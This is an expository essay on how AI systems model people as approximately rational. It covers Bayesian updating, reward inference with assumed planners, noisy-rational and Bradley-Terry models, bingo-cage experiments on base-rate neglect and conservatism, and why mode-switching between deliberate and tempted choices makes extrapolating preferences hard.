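# Can an AI that models people as approximately rational safely extrapolate from their irrational modes?

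## What it means to model a person as approximately rational

An AI system that recommends products, drives among pedestrians or runs errands for someone needs to predict what people will do. Its model of a person is the rule it uses to predict their next action from their goals, beliefs and situation. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have mostly built such rules by assuming that people pursue their goals rationally, then loosening the assumption because people plainly do not always do so. The resulting models are usually called "approximately rational". The term covers several different ideas, which can fit the same record of past behaviour and still give different predictions for a situation the AI has never observed.

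### Bayesian rationality

*(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), found no single agreed definition of rationality. Most models of people are based on Bayesian rationality, which has one part about belief and one about choice.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a rational person gives every possibility a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and these add up to 1. When the person learns something new, they drop the possibilities that the evidence excludes and proportionally scale up their degrees of belief in the rest. To choose by expected utility, the person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total.

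Suppose a woman wonders whether a café is open, and thinks the chances are even. She believes an open café has its lights on 90% of the time, and a closed one 30% of the time, because of the cleaners. That gives her four possibilities: open and lit (45%), open and dark (5%), closed and lit (15%), and closed and dark (35%). She then sees a light, which rules out the two dark possibilities. The remaining 45% and 15% scale up to 75% and 25%, so she is now 75% confident that the café is open. Suppose dinner there is worth 10 to her, a wasted walk 0, and soup at home 6. Before she saw the light, going out had an expected value of 5, so she would have stayed home. Now it has an expected value of 7.5, so she goes.

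This procedure does not determine the beliefs she starts with (philosophers disagree about whether anything should) or the values she puts on soup and dinner. Her equally rational neighbour, who values soup at 8, sees the same light and stays at home. So the AI cannot use the assumption of rationality to predict anyone's dinner unless it also knows, or guesses, what the person wants.

### The reward function and the planner

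Computer scientists represent a person's wants as a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the person values it. A second component, the planner, turns the reward function into behaviour, rationally or not.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, the full list of what the person would do in each situation. This is written p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of their biases. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest expected reward, and *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) defines irrationality as the deviation of a person's planner from that perfect one. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah, who has tried to learn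 planners with neural networks, gave the example of overconfidence. An overconfident planner overrates some actions' chances of success, so it selects actions that are unlikely to work, and this can happen even when the reward function is ordinary.

An AI observes a person's behaviour but not R or p. In reward inference (also called inverse reinforcement learning), it assumes a planner and works out which reward functions would have led that planner to the observed actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with Bayes' rule. Its program starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions, calculates how probable each one makes the observed choices, and updates the distribution accordingly, much as the woman updated her beliefs about the café.

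What an AI infers about a person's values depends heavily on the planner it assumes. If a man buys a doughnut and the AI assumes a perfect planner, it concludes that the doughnut was what he valued most. If it assumes a planner that gives in to temptation, the same purchase is much weaker evidence of what he values. The AI still has to assume some planner, and *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes approximate rationality as enabling robots to infer rewards from behaviour.

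An AI could instead simply copy what people do. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), imitation works well when data are plentiful and new cases resemble old ones, and the paper cites highway driving as a success. Armstrong and Mindermann say a reward function is preferable when the AI must outperform the human, transfer to new environments, or be interpretable. Transferring to new environments is extrapolation, which means using a model fitted to observed behaviour to predict actions or infer wishes in situations unlike those observed. For example, an AI that has learned the woman's taste for soup can probably still rely on it in another city, where her route to the café is useless.

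But to predict what she will do in the other city, the AI needs her planner as well as her tastes, and it has to assume that the planner also carries over. A related problem arises when the observed agent is itself an AI. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can conclude when the agent's internal picture of the world is uncertain. The observer can infer a set of actions the agent might take once conditions shift, but that set may be wider than the observer would like.

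### Three meanings of "approximately rational"

The most common reading is that people are rational apart from random error. Under this assumption, called noisy rationality, people choose better options more often than worse ones, and their errors follow no pattern. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably they pick the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows their choices approach perfection. In the interview with Filan, Shah defends the model because it assumes very little, only that every action has a decent probability and that better actions have a higher one. Paul Christiano, in an essay on inferring goals from behaviour, objects that humans are "not rational agents with some noise on top" and describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes. He allows that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving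 from one place to another, but doubts that it can work for designing a city.

A different reading is that people are as rational as their memory, time and attention permit. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted a standard of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. On his account, people "satisfice", which means they take the first option that is good enough. A stricter related view, bounded optimality, is that people make the best decisions possible with the resources they have.

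*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone looking for a misplaced phone in seemingly irrelevant places. In the paper's model, the person's memory of what they saw and did becomes corrupted. They then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the corrupted memory and choose the best action given the resulting belief. The search looks foolish to an onlooker who knows where the phone is, but the only fault is in the person's memory. An AI can model this forgetting, and if it knows how fast the person forgets, it can partly predict which wrong places they will search.

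The remaining possibility is that a person is rational in some modes and not in others. A mode is a way of deciding that stays stable for a while and follows its own rule, such as careful deliberation or reacting to temptation. The idea owes much to psychologists' dual-process theories, which contrast a fast, intuitive System 1 with a slow, deliberate System 2. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, turned the contrast into a formula. The probability that someone picks option x from a menu S is

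α · [1 if x is the best option in S, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · w(x) / (sum of w over all options in S)

The deliberate system decides with probability α, and it always takes the best option. Otherwise the intuitive system decides, and it picks each option with probability proportional to a weight w, which may reflect how salient or familiar the option is. The two systems can rank the same options in opposite orders. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, sketch a similar mixture for an AI to use. Their deliberate system also makes noisy errors, however, and its reliability may depend on the situation.

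Neither formula represents a mode that lasts over time, but some models of behavioural experiments, in which people do many trials in a row, do. According to *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025), the assumption that a person uses a single strategy throughout is often false in practice. In its model, people alternate between an "engaged" strategy, in which they learn from rewards, and a "lapsed" one, which amounts to guessing. Mood and emotion are among the factors that may make them switch. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) also treats engagement as a hidden state, and a person's state on one trial affects the probability of each state on the next.

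Suppose a person orders food through an AI assistant, choosing each time between a healthy meal and a doughnut. They pick the doughnut 10% of the time when deliberating and 70% of the time when reacting to temptation. These percentages are invented, but Evans and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a character named Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café and ends up eating at a doughnut shop on the way. The assistant can see the orders, the menu and the clock, but not which mode the person is in. Their overall doughnut rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how their orders divide between the two modes.

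This is also why modes are the hardest of the three to extrapolate. If the person's errors were random, the assistant would carry a reward function and a value of β into the new situation; if they came from poor memory, it would carry a rate of forgetting instead of β. These estimates could be wrong, but the same rule would apply in the old and new situations. For a person with modes, the assistant needs a rule for each mode and an estimate of how often each will be active, and that frequency may change in the new situation. If the person orders at midnight instead of noon, or the menu has photographs, the overall rate can rise even though the 10% and the 70% stay the same. If the assistant has only observed the person deliberating, it has no rule for how they act when tempted.

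Masatlioglu and Vu have a more hopeful result. They prove that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover the deliberate ranking, the intuitive weights and α, which can then be used to predict choices from unobserved menus. In the basic model, though, α is the same for every menu. They also study a version in which α varies, and modeling a person whose temptation depends on the menu would require something like it.

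The person can also be described as having a single, larger planner that includes the rule for switching. This is formally correct but doesn't help much. As Shah pointed out to Filan, a single planner can always prescribe one action in one environment and a different action in another. The claim that someone uses the same planner everywhere therefore has content only if the planner is also reasonably simple. In the food example, the simple thing to carry over would be the switching rule, but the orders give only indirect evidence of it.

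### Predicting people and serving them

A restaurant deciding how many doughnuts to bake needs to predict orders, so its model has to reproduce the 70%. The assistant's job is to get the person what they want, and it should treat much of the 70% as a mistake if the person regrets those orders.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive theories, normative standards and prescriptive theories. Descriptive theories predict what people decide, normative standards define what counts as deciding well, and prescriptive theories recommend what a particular kind of creature should do. A prescriptive theory draws on both of the others. For example, someone designing an arithmetic course needs to know the correct sums and how children get them wrong. An assistant that aims to help people likewise needs both a standard for good decisions and a descriptive model of how people decide.

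An AI can predict a person's behaviour well and still completely misunderstand what the person wants. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An AI could correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, but if it mistook that prediction for a wish, it would keep buying the cigarettes. Christiano argues that even a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour only lets an AI imitate people. To do better than the person, the AI needs an account of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, because that account determines which parts it keeps and which it discards.

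Impatience illustrates both uses of the model, forecasting and advising. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Evans and colleagues use a simple formula for hyperbolic discounting that reproduces this pattern by dividing the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Today's $100 is then worth 100 and tomorrow's $110 is worth 55, but a month ahead the $110 is worth more, at about 3.44 to 3.23. When day 30 arrives, the person switches and takes the $100. A forecast has to include this switch, but an adviser has reason to treat it as a problem to solve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that correcting such inconsistencies may be a positive role for an AI that acts on someone's behalf.

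Correcting for apparent irrationality is not always warranted. People change their minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, so conflicting preferences on Monday and Friday do not prove that someone was irrational on either day. Somebody who planned to eat salad but ordered a doughnut after a bad morning might still endorse that choice later. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) separates the user's immediate evaluation of what an assistant did from the user's reflective assessment, at a specified later time, of whether it was beneficial. The reflective assessment is a better target for the assistant than the user's clicks. But someone still has to choose the later time, and the user could judge the doughnut differently that evening than at their next medical check-up.

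### What "safely" requires

An AI extrapolates safely if its errors stay small, or if someone notices them, or if someone can undo them.

The standard measure of an error's size is regret, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the value the AI could have achieved under the person's true reward function minus the value it did achieve. If the healthy meal is worth 10 to the person on reflection and the doughnut 6, an assistant that orders the doughnut incurs a regret of 4. The AI cannot calculate its regret with any confidence, because it is unsure of the true reward function. This is a reason to care about the other two conditions, which depend less on its model. An assistant can read the order back before placing it, or use a restaurant that accepts cancellations for ten minutes. Heitzig and Potham go further and design an AI that tries to keep people able to reach a wide range of possible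 goals, instead of trying to learn what they currently want. They argue that this gives it reasons to ask for confirmation and to avoid irreversible changes. Their AI still depends on a model of how people behave given a goal, so it can also go wrong if that model is mistaken.

The conditions also depend on one another. Being able to cancel a standing order does little good if nobody looks at it. Lunch meets all three conditions because a wrong meal does little harm, the person sees the mistake, and there is another chance tomorrow. If the same assistant used a model of the same person to choose pension contributions, a mistake could grow for thirty years before anyone found it.

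## How far people depart from Bayes' rule

Experimenters can test the belief half of Bayesian rationality on its own. They tell people how probable something is, show them evidence, and compare their revised estimates with the one Bayes' rule gives. By the 1970s psychologists had found errors in both directions. In conservatism, which Ward Edwards described in 1968, people move too little from the prior, the probability they started with. In base-rate neglect, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated in 1973, people give the prior too little weight. An AI that models people needs to account for how common each error is and whether someone who makes it in one task will make it in another.

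### The bingo-cage experiment

El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, tried to count how many people follow each rule. They tested 257 students at four Californian institutions, using two bingo cages. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. In each round, the experimenters drew one of six numbered balls to choose a cage. They announced beforehand which numbers would select A, so the students knew that its prior probability was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The students were then told the results of six draws with replacement from the chosen cage, but not which cage it was, and wrote down which one they thought it was.

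Each student made between 14 and 21 of these decisions, for a total of 4,520. Students in one room received a flat fee, while those in the other earned a $10 bonus if their answer to one randomly selected round was correct. Nobody found out how they had done until the end of the session, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes.

Replacing one G in the sample with an N doubles the odds that the balls came from cage A. Raising the prior from 1/3 to 1/2, or from 1/2 to 2/3, also doubles the odds, so each step in the prior has the same effect as replacing one ball. A Bayesian therefore picks A after at least five N balls when the prior is 1/3, at least four when it is 1/2, and at least three when it is 2/3.

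Someone who ignores the prior needs four N balls every time. Kahneman and Tversky explain this behavior by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge a sample by how closely it resembles its possible sources. Four N and two G exactly matches the composition of cage A, and three of each exactly matches cage B. The conservative rule in El-Gamal and Grether's results treats each step in the prior as worth two balls, so a student who follows it needs six N balls, then four, then two.

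Suppose the prior for cage A is 1/3 and four N balls come up. Cage A produces that result 32.9% of the time and cage B 23.4%. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.110 for A and 0.156 for B, so the probability of A is 0.110 / 0.266, or about 0.41. A Bayesian picks B, and someone who ignores the prior picks A. With five N balls the probability of A rises to 0.58, so the Bayesian switches to A, but the conservative stays with B.

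| N balls (prior for A is 1/3) | Probability of A | Bayesian picks | Ignoring the prior | Overweighting the prior | Students who picked A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | B | B | B | 9% |
| 4 | 0.41 | B | A | B | 38% |
| 5 | 0.58 | A | A | B | 75% |

The 38% who picked A after four N balls made the choice they would make if they ignored the prior, and the 25% who picked B after five made the conservative choice. Some of them may have made careless errors, though, since 9% of students picked A after three N balls, when all three rules lead to B.

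### Fitting a rule to each student

To separate rules from slips, El-Gamal and Grether looked at each student's whole record. Seven possible samples and three priors make 21 situations, and there are more than two million ways to assign a cage to each of them. They considered only the 512 rules that have a cutoff for each prior, above which the student picks A. They then assumed that each student follows one cutoff rule for the whole session, except that on any decision the student chooses at random with probability ε. Since a random choice agrees with the rule half the time, the student departs from it with probability ε/2. If x of a student's t decisions agree with a rule, the probability of that record is

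(1 − ε/2)^x · (ε/2)^(t − x)

This is a mixture model, which treats the population as groups that follow different rules. The fitting procedure searches for the set of rules that makes everyone's choices most probable, assigning each student to the rule in the set that they broke least often. Extra rules always improve the fit, so El-Gamal and Grether subtracted a penalty for each one.

| Rules allowed | Bayes' rule | Ignoring the prior | Overweighting the prior | ε |
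|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 257 (100%) | | | 0.380 |
| Two | 162 (63%) | 95 (37%) | | 0.302 |
| Three | 120 (47%) | 93 (36%) | 44 (17%) | 0.277 |

With the penalty, a model with two rules came out best. An ε of 0.302 means that about 15% of decisions went against the student's assigned rule. When El-Gamal and Grether allowed a third rule, the Bayesian group lost 42 members and the group that ignored the prior lost only two. So the 63% in the Bayesian group probably includes many people who lean towards conservatism.

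The group counts are also less certain than they look. El-Gamal and Grether simulated thousands of students who all used Bayes' rule with an ε of 0.3, and their method put about 15% of them in the wrong group. The method also underestimates ε, because it gives each student whichever rule makes them look most consistent. When El-Gamal and Grether let each student belong partly to several groups, the conservative share fell from 17% to 12% and ε rose to 0.296. They concluded that the students as a whole were not Bayesian, but that Bayes' rule was still the rule a student was most likely to use.

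### Counting people, choices or losses

Thirty years later, *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the choices of 221 of these students. It measured accuracy, the share of a student's choices that match a perfect Bayesian's, and efficiency, the student's chance of naming the correct cage divided by the Bayesian's. The students' average accuracy was 80.9%, but their efficiency was 92.5%.

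The two figures differ because some mistakes lower a student's chance of being right much more than others. With a prior of 1/3 and four N balls, a student who picks A is right 41% of the time instead of 59%. With three N balls, the same choice is right 26% of the time instead of 74%. Both mistakes count equally against accuracy, but the second lowers the chance of being right by nearly three times as much, and most of the students' mistakes were in close cases like the first. Efficiency was higher in two other experiments that Mu and colleagues reanalyzed. It was 96.5% for 79 students in Wisconsin who did a very similar task, and 96% for 22 people in a Virginia laboratory who reported probabilities instead of choosing a cage. In an online version of the Virginia experiment, it was 91%.

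These percentages make people look closer to Bayesian than they are. In the Californian task, a perfect Bayesian names the right cage 70% of the time. Someone tossing a coin is right 50% of the time, and so has an efficiency of 71%. An efficiency of 92.5% is therefore only about three quarters of the way from guessing at random to following Bayes' rule perfectly.

Either systematic bias alone would lower efficiency only slightly. A student who always ignored the prior, without slips, would be right about 67% of the time, for an efficiency of about 95%. The conservative rule has an efficiency of about 97%. The average student lost more than either bias would explain, so the rest of the loss must come from inconsistency. Ignoring the prior has such a small effect only because the priors stay between 1/3 and 2/3. It reduces efficiency far more when one possibility is rare.

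How irrational these students were depends on the measure. Between 37% and 53% of them followed a rule other than Bayes', depending on how many rules the model allowed. About 19% of their choices differed from a Bayesian's, and they lost 7.5% of the success a Bayesian would have had. An AI predicting individual choices needs the 19% figure, preferably broken down by situation. If it is deciding whether to correct someone, the 7.5% loss is more relevant.

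A less biased person can even do worse than a more biased one. In the Virginia experiment, Mu and colleagues classified 45% of people as "noisy Bayesians", who weighted the prior and the evidence about correctly but made large calculation errors. The others were conservative, but their calculation errors were less than half as large. Based on the probabilities people reported, the conservatives would have picked the correct source more often.

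The shares also depend on the model that the researcher fits. El-Gamal and Grether's ε is the same in every situation, so their model predicts as much guessing when the answer is obvious as when it is nearly a toss-up. Mu and colleagues used a more flexible model, in which the person's perceived odds are

log(odds of A) = a + b · log(evidence ratio) + c · log(prior odds)

The evidence ratio is how many times more probable the sample is under cage A than under cage B. A Bayesian has a = 0 and b = c = 1. If b is larger than c, the person leans towards ignoring the prior, and if c is larger, they lean towards conservatism. The person's choice of cage is also somewhat noisy, which matters most when the perceived odds are close to even. This model fitted the Californian choices much better. It put about half the students in a group that overweights the evidence, compared with 37% in the two-rule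 version of the 1995 model.

Choices only partly reveal beliefs. If someone's b and c both double, their beliefs become more extreme, but without noise they pick the same cage as before. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) points out that conservatism is similarly ambiguous, because a person who moves too little from the prior may be overweighting the prior or underweighting the evidence. In the cages, counting a step in the prior as two balls leads to the same choices as counting each ball at half its value. An AI can ignore the difference if it only needs to predict the choice, but to decide what to tell the person, it needs to know whether they misunderstood the prior or the draws.

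Incentives change some of these measures more than others. When El-Gamal and Grether allowed for two rules, they assigned 68% of the students who could earn the bonus to Bayes' rule, against 58% of those on a flat fee. ε was 0.257 for the first group and 0.352 for the second. But Mu and colleagues found efficiencies of 93.5% and 92.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Grether's earlier *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980) confirmed that people neglect the prior when they are inexperienced or have no money at stake, but the evidence for other people was less clear.

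Mu and colleagues also gave the Wisconsin task to several versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5's efficiency was 85%, well below the students', and GPT-4o's was 97.5%, slightly above theirs. An AI that is good at such problems therefore cannot predict people's answers by assuming they will match its own.

### One person, several rules

The 1995 model assumes that each student follows one rule for the whole session. If a student ignored the prior for ten rounds and then began to use it, the model would assign the rule that fit more of the student's responses and count the rest as random error. Its ε may therefore include some switching between rules as well as slips, and there is no way to tell from the estimates how much is switching. Mu and colleagues found almost no change in performance between the first and last thirds of the sessions, which is evidence against steady learning, but students could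 still have gone back and forth between rules.

Grether (1992), in *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic*, found that subjects appeared to use different strategies in equivalent problems after observing different data, a result he called "unsettling". Other researchers had found that people respond to a problem's wording or setting. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, for example, examined whether people's use of base rates depends on how they represent the problem to themselves. Wording and setting could not explain Grether's result, because all his problems involved bingo cages and the subjects could watch the random draws. When he offered no money for accuracy, nonsensical answers became three times as common, though most people still answered reasonably. A few careless subjects may therefore account for much of what looks like irrationality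 in unpaid experiments.

In the Wisconsin experiment, which El-Gamal and Grether ran in 1999, the same people did two versions of the task on successive days. One was the six-ball Californian version, and the other used seven draws from cages with 40% and 60% N balls. Judging by resemblance is harder with seven draws because the sample cannot exactly match either cage. Mu and colleagues fitted their model to the six-ball choices and used it to predict the seven-ball ones. The predictions for the group were fairly accurate, even though N balls in that version were evidence for cage B instead of cage A.

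When they fitted the model separately to the seven-ball choices, however, the share of people using an efficient rule rose from 32% to 77%, and a statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that people had used the same rules in both versions. Average efficiency nevertheless fell from 96.5% to 95.5%, because the people who still relied on resemblance made noisier choices. An assistant's forecast of how a group will respond may therefore carry over to a new task even when a label such as "ignores priors" does not carry over for an individual. Distinguishing real changes of rule from random errors takes longer records and statistical methods designed for the purpose.

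### When people overreact and when they underreact

Researchers have more recently run experiments to find out why people update their beliefs too much or too little. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) propose that people usually know which direction evidence should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. People would therefore treat all evidence as closer to average strength than it is, and so overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

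To test this, they showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely the card was to have come from each deck. People underreacted when the decks were very different and overreacted when the less common suit made up more than 40% of each deck. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Previous experiments of this kind had not used such weak evidence, which helps explain why laboratory studies so often report underreaction.

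The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game progressed. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock option markets moved too much when the outcome was far off, and this excess disappeared or reversed near the end. These markets are weaker evidence about individuals, because a price combines the beliefs of many traders with their attitudes to risk. But they make it hard to attribute the effect to confusion about an artificial task.

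How people depart from Bayes' rule also depends on the number of possibilities they consider. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) varied the number of bags that a colored ball might have come from. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most of them overreacted, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags increased to eleven. Ba and colleagues suggest that people first focus on the possibilities that the evidence brings to mind most strongly, which exaggerates its effect, and then process the evidence imprecisely, which dampens the effect. The dampening is stronger than the exaggeration when there are two bags, but weaker when there are more. A follow-up, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2025), supports this explanation by finding that people underreacted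 in both simple and complex settings when nothing made one possibility stand out.

The direction of people's error can even depend on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer the underlying state or to forecast an outcome. Inferring is roughly like judging whether a café is well run, and forecasting is like guessing how busy it will be tomorrow. People underreacted to the information when inferring and overreacted when forecasting.

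Framing affects how strongly some people react to evidence, but apparently has no effect on others. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compares a plain urn problem with a version told as a story, and estimates the strength of people's reactions on a scale where 1 is correct. Among subjects whose behavior best fitted a Bayesian-style updating rule, the average was 2.1 for the urn and 3.3 for the story. In another group, which the paper calls "Bayes-Reset", it was about 2.1 for both.

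These results are a problem for an AI that learns one correction and applies it everywhere. Suppose a user underreacts in problems with two possibilities and strong evidence, and the AI learns from these to predict a smaller change of mind than Bayes' rule implies. If the user then gets a weak hint about which of five restaurants is best, that correction may well go in the wrong direction, and the AI's forecast could be worse than if it had assumed the user was perfectly Bayesian. The direction of the error depends on things the AI can often observe, such as how many options there are and what the user is trying to judge, so the AI could use these to choose a better correction.

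### Can a Bayesian model show that people are rational?

Many cognitive scientists describe the mind as doing Bayesian inference, and their models can reproduce a good deal of human error. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) argues that these models cannot show that people are rational, or nearly so, even if they describe the mind correctly.

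Levy's argument begins with the calculations people make. Exact Bayesian inference is usually too demanding for a brain, so most current models assume that people use a procedure that needs less computation. In one model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running a rough mental simulation a few times. But Bayesian rationality, as philosophers understand it, requires people to follow Bayes' rule exactly, and a simpler procedure can produce classic fallacies. In one experiment, people judged it more probable that a tower would fall and its red bricks would land in front of the blue ones than that it would fall at all. This cannot be right, because the bricks can land that way only if the tower falls. Supporters of the simulation model suggest that people make this error because they sometimes simulate only part of the scene. Levy is willing to accept this explanation but says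 that the error is still a fallacy.

One reply Levy considers is that people are at least approximately Bayesian. He answers that "approximation" normally implies either a deliberate attempt to get near the right answer with less effort or a method that comes very close to it. A physicist's simulation usually meets both conditions. In most of these models, though, people are not deliberately taking a shortcut, and a handful of mental simulations is far too few to guarantee a close answer. He suspects that researchers have slipped from saying that their model contains an approximation to Bayes' rule to saying that the mind approximates it.

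The other reply is to change the standard to "resource rationality", Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths's version of bounded optimality, by which people are rational if they make the best use of the resources they have. Levy accepts that this may be a good way to study the mind, but he points out that it concerns how well people pursue their goals, while the original question was whether their beliefs follow the evidence. He would keep the stricter standard for contexts such as science, where it matters whether a conclusion is correct.

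Levy's argument is about what deserves to be called rational, which a model doesn't need to settle to predict people well, but his point about approximation does matter for prediction. Suppose a person faces the cages with a prior of 1/3 and five N balls, so the probability of A is 0.58. They imagine some cases instead of calculating the probability. Each case comes out as A with probability 0.58, and they go with the majority. With one imagined case they pick A 58% of the time, with five 65%, and with a hundred about 95%. All of these people fit a Bayesian model, but they behave differently. An AI that uses such a model has to estimate how many cases a person considers, and that number may fall when the person is tired or in a hurry.

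## Treating departures from rationality as random noise

Most AI systems that learn what people want assume noisy rationality. They treat every departure from the best choice as random error, with a single number, β, setting how common the errors are. They don't try to distinguish base-rate neglect from conservatism, or temptation from carelessness.

### The noisy-rational model

Under noisy rationality, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). The exponential turns any value, even a negative one, into a positive number, so every option has some chance. Dividing each of these numbers by their total gives the probabilities. For two options, A and B, the result is the logistic function of β times the difference in value:

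P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

| β | Chance of picking A if it is better by 0.5 | Chance of picking A if it is better by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 98% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The top row is random choice. In every other row, mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. The bingo-cage students also made most of their mistakes on such choices.

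The probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding 5 to every option's value doesn't change them. An AI also can't separate β from the size of the difference by watching someone choose between the same two options, because a difference of 2 with β at 1 produces the same 88% as a difference of 1 with β at 2. Researchers therefore often fix β at 1 and accept whatever units result.

Perfect rationality cannot explain someone who chooses differently on different days. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021), Alice goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. If she were perfectly rational and preferred that bar, she would go there every time. The noisy-rational model fits her behavior with a reward difference of about 0.2 between the bars.

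Economists call the formula the logit model. *Logit* (Train, 2012) describes it as by far the easiest and most widely used model of choice among separate options, because its probabilities are simple to calculate and interpret. It is also useful in robotics because it covers many kinds of behavior. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice among all the routes a person could have shown the robot, and a comparison as a choice between two. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to let it continue, so the robot can infer that its next action would have had a low reward.

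Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a weak assumption. If an AI knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, and assumes that the choices are otherwise as unpredictable as possible, it arrives at the noisy-rational model, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. This is a good argument for the model when the AI knows nothing else about the person's mistakes, but a much weaker one when it knows, for example, that they mostly happen at night.

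### Training language models on preferences

Developers also use the two-option formula to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second AI system, the reward model, learns to score each response, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the probability that people prefer one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

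This version is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Lambert writes that most preference tuning of language models uses it, although learning from human feedback is now only one of several stages that follow a model's initial training. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used Bradley–Terry models as the main source of reward for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Robotics researchers still use the general formula. *MAVRL* (2026), for instance, simulates people with one β for comparisons and another for demonstrations.

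Few of these researchers believe that human error is random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, says that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it makes training simple, but that it does not capture every source of variation in people's preferences. Nie and colleagues guarded against one such source by filtering out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that their model would not learn to score responses on superficial features.

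### From choices to values

Reward inference uses the formula in reverse, to estimate values from choices. Suppose an assistant observes a person choosing between a healthy meal and a doughnut 100 times, and the person orders the doughnut 40 times. The assistant has to estimate d, the value of the doughnut minus the value of the healthy meal.

The assistant first uses the formula to calculate p, the chance of a doughnut order, for each possible d. It then calculates the likelihood, which is how probable that value of d makes the whole record:

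p^40 × (1 − p)^60

The likelihood is highest when p is 0.4, the observed share. Solving the logistic formula for the difference in value gives

d = ln(0.4 / 0.6) / β

With β at 1, d is about −0.41, so the assistant infers a mild preference for the healthy meal.

Suppose instead that a Bayesian assistant considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: the doughnut is better by 1, or the healthy meal is. After seeing one doughnut order, it is 73% confident that the person prefers doughnuts if β is 1, and 99.3% confident if β is 5. So in Bayesian inference, β also determines how much the assistant trusts each choice as evidence.

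### One estimate for two modes

Now suppose the 100 orders came from the person described earlier, who picks the doughnut 10% of the time when deliberating and 70% of the time when tempted. Half the orders came from each mode, so 40% were doughnuts. The assistant doesn't know this, so it forecasts a 40% chance of a doughnut for every order, which is 30 percentage points too high when the person is deliberating and 30 points too low when they are tempted.

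| Orders the assistant has seen | Share of doughnuts | Estimated d (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate only | 10% | −2.20 |
| Half deliberate, half tempted | 40% | −0.41 |
| Tempted only | 70% | +0.85 |

If the deliberate orders reflect what the person really wants, the mixed record makes a strong preference for the healthy meal look weak. An assistant that sees only evening orders, when the person is always tempted, infers the opposite preference.

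A different β would not fix either problem. Setting β to 2 halves the estimate from the mixed record to −0.20, and setting it to 0.5 doubles the estimate to −0.81, but the forecast stays at 40%. The problem is worse for the evening orders, because under this model someone who prefers the healthy meal never picks the doughnut more than half the time, even at β = 0, where they choose at random. A doughnut rate of 70% therefore fits the model only if the person prefers doughnuts.

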